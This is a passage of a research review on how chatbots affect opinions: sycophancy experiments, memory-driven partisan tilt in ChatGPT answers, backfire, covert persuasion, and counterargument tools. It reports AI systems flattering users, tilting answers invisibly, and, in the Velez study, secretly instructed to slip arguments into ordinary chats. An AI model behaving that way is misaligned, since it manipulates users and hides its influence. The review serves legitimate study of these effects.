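Political opinions seem to move less. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their view, some with one instructed to question it, and some with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

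Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that people became 2.68 percentage points more extreme after talking to a flattering chatbot and 2.28 points less extreme after talking to a disagreeable one, compared with the control group. Flattery also raised certainty by 4.04 points. These shifts are small, though they came from one brief chat. The chatbot without special instructions did not make people significantly more extreme, which surprised the researchers.

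The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of validation and facts separately. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the flattering one ended up more extreme than people who talked to the disagreeable one. When the chatbots only validated or disagreed, without facts, there was no such difference. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the chat. A designer could therefore keep a warm tone and still avoid most of the effect on opinions by changing which facts the chatbot presents.

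Cheng and colleagues studied personal quarrels in two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people imagined being someone in a dispute from a Reddit forum. Other users had judged that person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the person's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users. In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

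People who got the flattering reply to the imagined dispute rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who got the critical one. For real conflicts, the difference was 1.04 points. Flattery also made people less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 points in the imagined dispute and 0.49 points in real conflicts. When Cheng and colleagues published the work in *Science* in March 2026, they added a third experiment in which some people believed that a human had written the reply. Those people trusted the writer more, but flattery had the same effect on their judgment as on the other participants'.

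These experiments can't show how much of the difference came from the flattery. The other replies disapproved of what the person had done, so criticism may have lowered people's conviction as much as flattery raised it. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, from May 2026, did include a neutral chatbot in its studies, and found less of an effect. In one study of 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation about a conflict with a flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Another study assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Flattery made no detectable difference to intellectual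 humility compared with neutrality, and people felt no more certain of their views, but they did become a little less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,510 participants to each make ten of 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest some money, or how much tax a household owes. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes.

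The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after chatting with it than they did without a chat. Their final choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations without a chat, and the gap was 0.22 smaller after one, a reduction of about a fifth. If agreement drives people to extremes, the gap should have grown. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would.

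A second chatbot had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning, which raised the supporting share to 77%. The extra flattery cancelled the benefit, leaving a gap statistically indistinguishable from the one without a chat. At ordinary levels of flattery, the useful information in the conversation outweighed it. On questions with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, which is consistent with their finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less.

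I would not assume this result holds for politics. Few people see how much of $3 they give away as part of their identity, and Conlon and Schwardmann name politics and conflicts between groups as areas where flattery may do more harm. Still, their finding is consistent with the null result for the ordinary chatbot on gun control. Chatbots without special instructions did not measurably push people further in the direction they already favoured in either experiment. The number puzzle is the exception, perhaps because the assistant there controlled nearly all the evidence people saw.

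### A tilt that users can't see

A chatbot can also favour its user's views without flattering the user. Many chatbots now remember earlier conversations, and *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, examines whether this memory changes their political answers. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, 160 Americans in five states with competitive Senate races let researchers send questions through their ChatGPT accounts. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. The researchers sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off.

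The repeats matter because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. Two AI models from different companies rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) and were not told whether memory had been on. Turning memory on moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. It also made answers differ in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, which is roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale.

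The tilt is very small, and the figures are preliminary. The researchers measured what ChatGPT wrote, not whether it affected anyone's vote. But users would struggle to notice the tilt. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for contained an outright recommendation, and the tone and sources hardly differed. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized. A Republican who asks how tariffs have affected the country cannot see the answer a Democrat would get, and has not asked for one that suits Republicans.

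### The commercial cost of disagreeing

Companies have a reason to leave all this alone, because people like agreement. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering replies as better and were about 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. They often described the flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair". Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments likewise saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is awkward for anyone who builds a chatbot for balance, since users may well take its balance for bias. (Song and colleagues also found that people trusted their disagreeing chatbot less.)

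Most people still prefer a flattering chatbot after trying the alternatives. In one of the May 2026 studies, 500 people described a personal situation and briefly discussed it with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, which were unlabelled and came in random order. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective. So some people want to be challenged, but a company that wants to please the largest group would choose flattery.

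Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured the downsides of making an AI model objective. They compared four versions of one model. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and stay respectful, the ordinary version had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly flattering. They tested how well each version kept to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly pushed back. They also had 200 people each discuss a four-day week, content moderation and a ban on single-use plastics with one of the versions.

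| | Objective | Ordinary | Mildly flattering | Strongly flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after repeated pushback | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Discussions after which the person's opinion rating changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions after which the person was less confident | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

The objective version was the most reliable under pressure and the least popular. On five-point scales, people rated it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. They also found it the least respectful version, despite its instructions. It did not change opinions any more often. Naveed and Fain can't say whether people minded the disagreement itself or the chatbot's way of expressing it, which a company could fix much more easily.

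More encouragingly, the same figures show that neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one for respect, satisfaction or trust. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated their extra-flattering chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They also sent the study's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average, but this imbalance has not grown significantly since 2024. Users seem to want roughly as much agreement as they already get. If so, competition may do little to make chatbots more flattering, but a company that makes its chatbot much less flattering may still lose users, even if its written rules against flattery require the change.

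### From less flattery to more objections

Suppose a company accepts that flattery does harm and is willing to pay to remove it. Its chatbot can stop praising the user who asked about mail voting and still give them only the arguments they requested. Evidence that this plain reply is better than a flattering one doesn't show whether adding the point about recounts would improve it further.

Several of the remedies in these studies don't require an AI to raise objections. People solved the number puzzle more often when they saw unbiased examples, even though nobody argued against their guess. Users who don't want ChatGPT's answers to lean towards their party can turn its memory off. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the gap between people's choices narrowed by about another 0.011 standard deviations for each percentage point less support from the chatbot. If that pattern held down to an even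 split, a balanced chatbot would narrow the gap by about a further 0.13 standard deviations, and it could do so by presenting both sides by default, without arguing against anyone. Opposing considerations also had no more influence than supporting ones, which is some evidence against the idea that an objection is more useful because the user hasn't thought of it.

The results on certainty are a better argument for going further. Over the three weeks of the May 2026 study, people with the flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. On gun control, the disagreeable chatbot made people less extreme than a chat about pets did. Challenging people therefore seems to have an effect that merely not flattering them does not. Whether that effect is an improvement depends on whether people were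 too sure to begin with, which neither study could measure because gun control and most personal dilemmas have no established right answer. In the imagined disputes that Cheng and colleagues used, a crowd had already decided that the person was in the wrong. A chatbot hearing one side of a real quarrel has no such verdict, and it could do harm by pushing back on someone who was right to be angry.

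Cheng and colleagues' remark about neutral replies points to what may be another good reason for a chatbot to volunteer objections. If users hear "here are some things to consider" as approval, a chatbot that has stopped flattering them may still reassure them, and they will realize there is something to answer only if it objects explicitly. Researchers could easily test this by asking people after a neutral reply whether they think the chatbot agreed with them.

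Research on flattery doesn't apply to a user who asks for a one-sided list and gets one, since nobody has flattered them. The case for adding an objection rests on Mill and on Mercier and Sperber. It is stronger for a user who has offered a reason, such as the aunt's lost ballot, than for someone who needs three points for a debate in an hour. Mill would want the debater to hear the other side at some point, but not necessarily during that hour.

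## Do people change their minds or dig in?

An AI system that raises opposing arguments unasked could push users further towards their original view, an effect called backfire. For example, a user who distrusts mail voting might read that officials can recount paper ballots, think of three reasons why recounts don't help, and end up more opposed than before. If backfire were common, raising opposing arguments would polarize the people it was meant to make more open-minded, and there would be little reason to do it.

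### The evidence from before chatbots

Much of the research on backfire is older than today's chatbots. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying that it would retweet 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and campaigners on the other side. Before and after the month, people answered ten policy questions, which the researchers combined into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

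Republicans who got the offer became 0.12 points more conservative. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance. Bail and colleagues also report a shift of 0.60 points for Republicans who correctly answered every weekly question about the tweets. This larger figure mostly reflects how they calculated it, so it is weak evidence that closer reading had a larger effect. They attributed the whole group's movement to the sixth of them who passed every check, so the figure rises as the check gets stricter.

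A shift of 0.12 points is small for a month of tweets, but it was away from the views people were shown. Bail and colleagues could not identify the cause, which may have been the opposing arguments, seeing more politics of any kind, or irritation with prominent partisans, who tend to be more polarized than ordinary voters. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the result with a two-month experiment on Facebook, in which news from outlets on the other side reduced affective polarization. Both results could be right, since the Facebook result concerns feelings and the Twitter result concerns policy positions.

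The other well-known evidence for backfire comes from a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found there. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) looked for the same reaction on 52 issues, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarized issues where they expected backfire, but no correction produced it.

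These results come from correcting facts, so they don't settle what happens when an AI presents the case for a policy such as mail voting. Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018) is more relevant. They recorded people's views, randomly assigned them evidence or arguments to read, and checked whether supporters or opponents of a policy moved away from the position the material supported.

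- On gun control, 2,122 Americans saw no evidence or a graph from an invented academic article. Most of the effects were too small to detect. The clearest was that supporters of stricter laws who saw evidence against them became 7 or 8 percentage points less likely to support them.
- On the minimum wage, about 1,170 people watched two short videos. Supporters of a higher wage who saw two videos against it named a figure $1.70 lower than supporters who saw one video from each side.
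- On the death penalty, about 680 people with firm views read two invented research reports on whether it deters crime. Those for and against it both adjusted their beliefs about deterrence in the direction of the reports.

In 23 of the 24 estimates from these experiments, people's average views shifted in the direction of the information. (The corrections later made to the published article don't change this finding.) Guess and Coppock point out that a group's average can hide a few people who moved the other way. Their results therefore show that digging in is too rare or too weak to outweigh movement towards the argument, but they can't rule out that some people dig in.

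The death-penalty experiment also casts doubt on one of the oldest findings in this area. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students on both sides the same mixed evidence, and each side reported becoming more extreme. But the study had no comparison group, and people's reports of how their views changed may be inaccurate. Guess and Coppock added groups that saw other combinations of reports. Opponents of the death penalty who read one report on each side were slightly more inclined to believe in deterrence than opponents who read two inconclusive ones.

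### When the opponent is a chatbot

Unlike a retweet or a video, a chatbot can respond to the reason a person has just given. This might make its objections harder to dismiss, or it might just make them more annoying.

In an experiment by Song and colleagues, 83 students exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with a chatbot about whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Depending on the group, the chatbot opposed them, agreed with them or presented both sides. The opposing chatbot changed nearly twice as many stances as the balanced one, but the evidence is weak because each group had fewer than 30 people. This difference was statistically significant, but would not be after correcting for three comparisons. The difference between the opposing and agreeable chatbots narrowly missed significance.

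People rated their trust in the opposing chatbot at 4.56 out of 7, compared with 5.17 for the agreeable one and 5.49 for the balanced one. Several praised its reasoning, but three called it pushy or rigid, and two noticed that it changed its position when they changed theirs. It was instructed to disagree with whatever the user said, so anyone it convinced would then find it arguing for the view they had just given up. A chatbot that volunteers a point for mail voting can avoid this by keeping to that point rather than always disagreeing with the user.

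Each student then discussed the same topic with a research assistant who posed as another participant and followed a script to disagree with them. Students who had faced the opposing chatbot openly disagreed in 14% of exchanges, about as often as the other groups, but they expressed agreement less often than students who had talked to the agreeable chatbot (31% against 49%).

The best evidence of people digging in after talking to a chatbot comes from *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 336 Americans rated on an eight-point scale whether the government should spend less or more on defence, then discussed it with a chatbot that argued for cuts, argued for increases or stayed neutral. They then rated defence spending again, and wrote down their reasons both times.

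On average, people moved toward the position the chatbot argued for. Support for spending rose by 0.18 points after the chatbot that argued for increases, fell by 0.44 after the one that argued for cuts, and fell by 0.25 after the neutral one. Only the change after the chatbot that argued for increases differed significantly from the change after the neutral one. But Wise and colleagues report that the chatbot's case backfired with many people whose values clashed with it, including 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to the chatbot that argued for increases.

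The ratings don't bear this out.

| People and chatbot | Raised their rating | Left it unchanged | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, chatbot for more spending | 23 | 32 | 7 |
| Liberals, neutral chatbot | 9 | 50 | 9 |
| Conservatives, chatbot for less spending | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| Conservatives, neutral chatbot | 9 | 20 | 6 |

Wise and colleagues counted the 32 liberals as backfiring because of what they wrote, although their ratings did not change. One participant, for example, insisted on diplomacy over weapons and said the discussion had "crystalized" their thinking. Only seven liberals (11%) moved away from the chatbot's position, compared with 13% who moved the same way after talking to the neutral chatbot. Many liberals had started near the bottom of the scale and had little room to go lower, but that was true with either chatbot. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 moved away from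 the position of the chatbot that argued for cuts, and 9 of 35 moved the same way after talking to the neutral one, a difference of three people.

The written answers can still show changes that the ratings miss, because someone can keep the same rating and come away with more reasons for it, and defending a view is one way to find reasons. But if this counts as backfire, a person who hears an objection, answers it well and keeps their opinion counts as a failure. Wise and colleagues also suggest that people with extreme views are the most likely to become more entrenched, but their counts can't show this because they put slightly liberal and extremely liberal people in one group. The analysis also leaves out 178 of the 514 people who signed up, because they had connection errors, sent fewer than six messages or didn't finish the survey. If the most irritated people gave up early, the study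 would have missed some of the backfire.

In an experiment on genetically modified food, by contrast, the people with the most negative attitudes changed their views the most. *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (Altay, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that let people choose among rebuttals to the most common objections. Telling people only that scientists agree the food is safe improved their attitudes, but the rebuttals improved them much more. One of the researchers was Hugo Mercier, whose theory of reasoning predicts that people respond to good arguments from others.

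Some of that last result may only reflect that people at the bottom of a scale have more room to rise. Still, if strong opponents typically dug in, they should have moved least or become more opposed. The study is less informative about presenting both sides, because the chatbot answered objections to one side's case and had a scientific consensus behind it. A chatbot that rebutted every objection to mail voting would be advocating for it.

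### Less arguing back

In the explanation of backfire that Bail and colleagues describe, people think up replies to an argument they dislike, and those replies leave them more committed to their original view. If people argue back less with a machine than with a person, an AI should provoke less backfire.

People do seem to argue back less against an AI than against a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to persuade everyone of the opposite view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI has no real opinions or has fixed ones, so there is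 little point in trying to persuade it.

Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports related experiments by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025). People were more receptive to a message from the other side of a political question if they thought an AI had written it. In one experiment they were also more willing to share the counterarguments and look for more information about them, and in another they felt less animosity towards the other side. But people can be willing to listen without being persuaded. In the survey experiment that Hedrih reported, an AI label did not make policy messages more persuasive, though participants only read a message, while Tomaino's could answer and so had a chance to hold back.

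All this is good news for a designer who wants people to listen, but it is less favorable to Mercier and Sperber's theory, which depends on people defending their reasons to someone who objects. A user who thinks "it's only a chatbot" and doesn't contest the point about ballot tracking hasn't dug in, but hasn't tested their belief either. They may just have accepted the point, which could be a mistake if the chatbot's argument was weak.

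### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and the participants knew what they were there to discuss. Velez and colleagues studied what happens when a chatbot raises opposing views during ordinary use. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to use a chatbot platform they had built. It had web search, voice and a choice of two language models, and people could import their preferences from the assistant they already used. After four weeks of settling in, 3,160 people entered the experiment.

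The researchers divided them at random into three groups. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of a universal basic income. Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without those instructions. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one conversation with a second chatbot that openly argued against their view. Everyone could talk about whatever they liked, and earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

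The secret instructions told the model to mention basic income in passing when a conversation was about jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare, and to add one or two sentences for or against it. Someone who asked which jobs robots might replace, for example, could read that some people propose regular payments to everyone, and then a sentence on why that would be a good or a bad idea.

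Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale in the direction the chatbot argued (0.034 standard deviations), which is barely distinguishable from no effect. The single open conversation moved them by 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations). The figures of 1 and 21 percentage points come from converting these shifts into votes on an imaginary ballot proposal for $1,500 a month, with neutral answers counted as votes against. The covert effect on votes could be anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points.

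The most obvious reason for the difference is that basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. That nearly doubled the number of people reached. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching as many people without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

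But rarity explains only part of the gap. When the researchers adjusted for people who never encountered the argument, the covert effect doubled to 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. They also used people's earlier chats to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to raise the argument. The top third had more than twice as many conversations containing it as the bottom third (1.87 against 0.78), but were no more persuaded.

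Timing probably explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some people in the covert group had last read about basic income weeks earlier. For people who had an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the adjusted effect was 0.14, two fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This suggests that a passing counterargument has some effect, most of which fades within days, but it doesn't prove it, because people's own behaviour determined who had a recent opening.

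Nobody knows how quickly the 21-point shift would have faded. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. Some of the people who shifted may just have gone along with the chatbot until they finished the survey.

The experiment is fairly reassuring about backfire. On average, both supporters and opponents of a basic income moved towards the side the chatbot argued. The open conversation moved supporters more than opponents (0.42 standard deviations compared with 0.22). It may have had less effect on people with stronger views, although that depends on the method of analysis. The effect of covert persuasion did not vary with the strength of people's views.

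The covert chatbot's attempts to persuade were more noticeable than the researchers intended. Its users rated it slightly higher than ordinary users rated theirs for seeming biased and for trying to persuade them, by a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't trust it measurably less or send it fewer messages, though they were being paid to use it. The open chatbot seemed far more biased and persuasive than the covert one, and it was also far more effective.

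This offers some reassurance to a designer who wants balance. An occasional counterargument on one topic, mixed in with other content, is unlikely to change anybody's politics, but it is also unlikely to do much to weaken a firm opinion. An openly balanced chatbot would have more opportunities than the covert one, because it could respond to any contested view and wouldn't have to steer towards a single policy. Even so, Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 6% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

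### Why the results differ

Opinions on some topics are easier to change than others. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected few Americans to have settled views about it. Song and colleagues say their topic is abstract and unlikely to be part of anyone's identity. Guess and Coppock ran their gun-control study in the weeks after a mass shooting in Orlando, when the national debate was at its height, and found that people's policy preferences barely moved in either direction. Opinions about mail voting are probably harder to change among people who follow politics closely than in someone whose only complaint is a lost ballot.

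It is harder to tell how much the amount of persuasive content matters. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems persuaded people more than professional canvassers and champion debaters did, largely because they supplied more information. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speeds and message lengths. In a typical conversation where the covert chatbot raised basic income, its sentences naming the subject totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

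But the total difference is smaller than that. The covert group averaged a little over two such conversations each, so they read very roughly 120 words naming the policy, more than half as many as people read in the open chat. This count leaves out sentences that argued the point without naming the policy, and the open chat probably had more of those. Spreading the argument over eight weeks probably also weakened it, apart from any difference in length. Someone who has a whole conversation about basic income has to think about it, but someone who wants a budget can skip the sentence that mentions it. Bail and colleagues showed people much more opposing material than either group read, and it pushed Republicans away from the views it presented.

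Song and colleagues suggest that people tend to polarize when they passively read opposing views and to open up when they can discuss them. But people watched the minimum-wage videos passively too, and they still moved towards the arguments. Altay and colleagues found that attitudes improved greatly whether people chose arguments in the chatbot or saw the whole list at once. Dialogue may help for other reasons, but people don't seem to need it to respond well to an argument.

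The messenger is a more likely explanation. The Twitter accounts passed on messages from politicians and campaigners whom many of the Republicans presumably already disliked, and nobody picked those messages to inform or persuade them. The chatbots and the people in the minimum-wage videos were explaining a case. The results from Tomaino and from Lu, Tormala and Duhachek fit this explanation, since people seem to find an opposing argument less provoking when it doesn't come from an opponent. The obvious test would be to give the same people the same arguments from partisan politicians and from a chatbot, but no experiment has done this yet.

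An AI that makes only the opposing case should move opinions more than one that makes both cases, because it gives people no arguments for the view they already hold. Song and colleagues found this difference, which is one reason why results from persuasive chatbots are weak evidence of how far a balanced one would move people.

### When the average stays still

A study of a balanced chatbot may well find no change in average opinion, but that wouldn't show that the chatbot had no effect. Suppose half of a group of users oppose mail voting and rate it 2 on a seven-point scale, while the other half support it and rate it 6. They all read the main arguments on both sides. The average would stay at 4 if both halves moved one point toward the middle, and also if both moved one point toward the extremes.

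| What happens | Average of original opponents | Average of original supporters | Overall average | Average distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Everyone moves one point towards the middle | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Everyone digs in by one point | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Half of each side swaps places with the other | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The overall average is 4 every time, even when the chatbot has made everyone more extreme. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to track supporters and opponents separately. Conlon and Schwardmann did something similar by measuring the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions. Velez and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring movement towards the side the chatbot argued for, but that method doesn't work for a balanced chatbot, which argues both sides.

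Counting the people who change sides shows movement that the average opinion can conceal. In the laboratory test of BEA, more than a third of the people who received opposing arguments changed sides, while their average opinion moved only slightly. But the count leaves out people who moved closer to neutral without crossing it, and relying on it treats changing sides as the goal.

Showing people both sides had mixed effects in Guess and Coppock's minimum-wage study. People who watched one video from each side named a minimum wage about 50 cents higher than people who watched videos about routine legal requirements, though the figures mentioned in the videos may have pulled up their answers. The increase held for supporters, opponents and people in between, so the two sides did not move apart. But opponents who had seen both sides were slightly less in favour of any rise at all, although this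 difference could be due to chance after adjusting for their earlier views. One of the four pairings of videos also left opinions more spread out than before, which could mean that some people dug in or only that the videos persuaded some people more than others.

Balance can also work without changing anyone's position. An opponent of mail voting may read that officials can recount paper ballots, decide that this doesn't stop voters from being pressured at home, and keep their position. If they are less sure than before, as people were after the conversations in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, they have taken the argument into account, but a survey that measures only which side they are on will miss the change. Balance can work even if their confidence doesn't fall, since they may have been right about mail voting and already had a good answer to the argument.

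In the experiment by Song and colleagues, users of the balanced chatbot changed their stances no more often than users of the one that agreed with everything. To change as many stances as the opposing chatbot, the balanced one would have had to leave out the user's own side, and users would probably have trusted it less. Song and colleagues did not test whether its users could explain the opposing case better afterwards, which is the effect a balanced answer is most likely to have.

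## Do people reason better after hearing the other side?

A change of opinion is a poor measure of reasoning, because people can change their minds for bad reasons or keep their opinions for good ones. Suppose a user who opposes mail voting becomes a supporter after reading the false claim that nobody has ever committed fraud with a mail ballot. An opinion survey would record a change, but the user's reasons would be no better than before.

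### Ways to measure reasoning

Researchers have more direct measures of reasoning, but scores on any of them can also rise for reasons that have little to do with thinking better.

| Measure | How the mail-voting user might improve | What else could raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of arguments the person can give for each side | Lists four points in favour of mail voting instead of one | Copying points that the AI has just displayed |
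| Quality of those arguments | Judges prefer the new list without knowing which is which | Borrowing the AI's wording |
| Performance on a task | Weighs conflicting documents about mail voting and writes a sound recommendation | Practice, or letting the AI do part of the work |
| Self-reported reflection | Says the chat made them examine their reasons | Wanting to please the researchers |
| Perspective-taking | Says they understand supporters, or writes a case that could pass for a supporter's | Overestimating how much they understand |
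| Agreement with informed groups | Moves the way a group of citizens moved after studying the issue | An AI that simply recommends the group's conclusion |

BEA's engagement score and the Ulm group's eye tracking measure something earlier, namely what a person has heard or looked at.

Self-reports are the easiest of these measures to collect and probably the weakest. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people documents that varied in relevance, trustworthiness and stance, and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision on a civic question. People had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot throughout, some only in the first or last third of the time, and some not at all.

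Among people given 30 minutes, those who started on their own wrote better essays than those who had the chatbot from the start, but among people given 10 minutes, having the chatbot from the start helped. People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so a study that relied on those ratings would have missed both effects.

The chatbot in that experiment was a general assistant that hadn't been told to disagree. But if timing matters in the same way for counterarguments, an AI should let users who aren't in a hurry give their own reasons before it raises an objection.

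### Considering the opposite

The idea that a prompt can make people reason more fairly predates chatbots. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) proposed that several biases arise from the same failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. Telling people to be fair does little to help, since most think they already are. Asking them to consider the opposite gives them a specific task, such as judging whether the methods of a study that supports their view would look as good if the results had gone the other way.

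In two experiments with 150 people, Lord and colleagues tested whether considering the opposite reduces bias. One was about how people judge new evidence on a social issue, and the other was about how they check their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers either told people to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, these prompts corrected bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

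A chatbot can ask the mail-voting user, "Would you trust this report on lost ballots if it had found that hardly any go missing?" Or it can show them the case for mail voting, as BEA and ArguMentor would.

A more recent test is less encouraging. *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) is a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the study plan before anyone knew the results. It compared three techniques for reducing confirmation bias: considering the opposite, teaching people about bias, and appealing to social norms. People who received none of these preferred to read material that agreed with them, and judged evidence for their own views more favourably. Appealing to norms made people's choice of reading less one-sided, but there was little evidence that considering the opposite did. None of the three techniques significantly changed how people judged the evidence.

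This makes it risky to assume that a chatbot can improve anyone's reasoning by adding a line such as "Have you considered the other side?" It doesn't refute the 1984 result, because the technique's success may depend on how and when someone uses it.

### Reading and debating with an AI

Counterarguments might help more than reminders because readers don't have to think of the opposing arguments themselves. *ArguMentor* tested this on 24 people, who each read one opinion piece without help and then another with a reading tool's counterarguments beside it. After each piece, they listed the claims and counterarguments they could think of and answered ten questions about matters such as the author's assumptions. They could not look back at the article or the tool.

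People wrote more counterarguments after using ArguMentor, from 60% more for articles on share buybacks to 250% more for articles on feminism. They answered 78% of the test questions correctly, up from 60%. Three experienced debate judges compared pairs of counterarguments without knowing which had been written after using the tool. All three agreed on 35 of the 48 pairs, and in 71% of those they preferred the counterargument written after using ArguMentor.

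Some of this improvement probably has little to do with reasoning. Participants had just read counterarguments to the same article, so listing some of them was partly a test of memory. The researchers, Priya Pitre and Kurt Luther, noticed that people usually added their own details instead of repeating the AI. But people also took longer when they used the tool, and produced about as many counterarguments per minute as they did without it. Everyone read the unassisted article first, to stop them from imitating the tool, so they had already practised the questions by the second article. All 24 participants rated the tool's helpfulness at 5 out of 5, which may partly reflect how they were recruited. The researchers began with five people from a gaming group and asked each participant to recommend another.

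People's answers to the test questions are the best evidence that they reasoned better, because the tool didn't supply those answers. No comparison group read both articles without the tool, so it's unclear how much of the 18-point rise came from practice.

A more basic problem with treating ArguMentor as a remedy for one-sided thinking is that it generates counterarguments to the article, not to the reader's own views. If a user who already opposes mail voting opens an article praising it, ArguMentor will supply more reasons to oppose it, and the user will probably write an excellent list of counterarguments without questioning their own view. Pitre and Luther themselves say there isn't enough evidence that using the tool changes how people think. Testing that would require having people read something new without the tool.

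Experiments with a proper comparison group have found smaller gains. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that added missing arguments to group discussions. In the first of its two studies, participants raised an average of 16.2 distinct arguments per group with the bot, compared with 14.7 without it. In the second, the increase was 8% when the bot was labeled as an AI moderator and nearly 13% when it was labeled only "Moderator". An extra argument or two per group is useful, though participants may have taken some of them from the bot.

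Debating an AI demands more of people than reading its arguments. In an experiment by Tanprasert and colleagues, summarized in Ryu's (2024) seminar presentation of *Debate Chatbots to Facilitate Critical Thinking on YouTube*, 36 Americans watched videos about tipping and online meetings in which the YouTuber shared their opinion. A chatbot then argued the opposite. In its persuasive style, it explained the advantages of its own position and showed that it understood the viewer's. In its "eristic", or quarrelsome, style, it attacked the viewer relentlessly.

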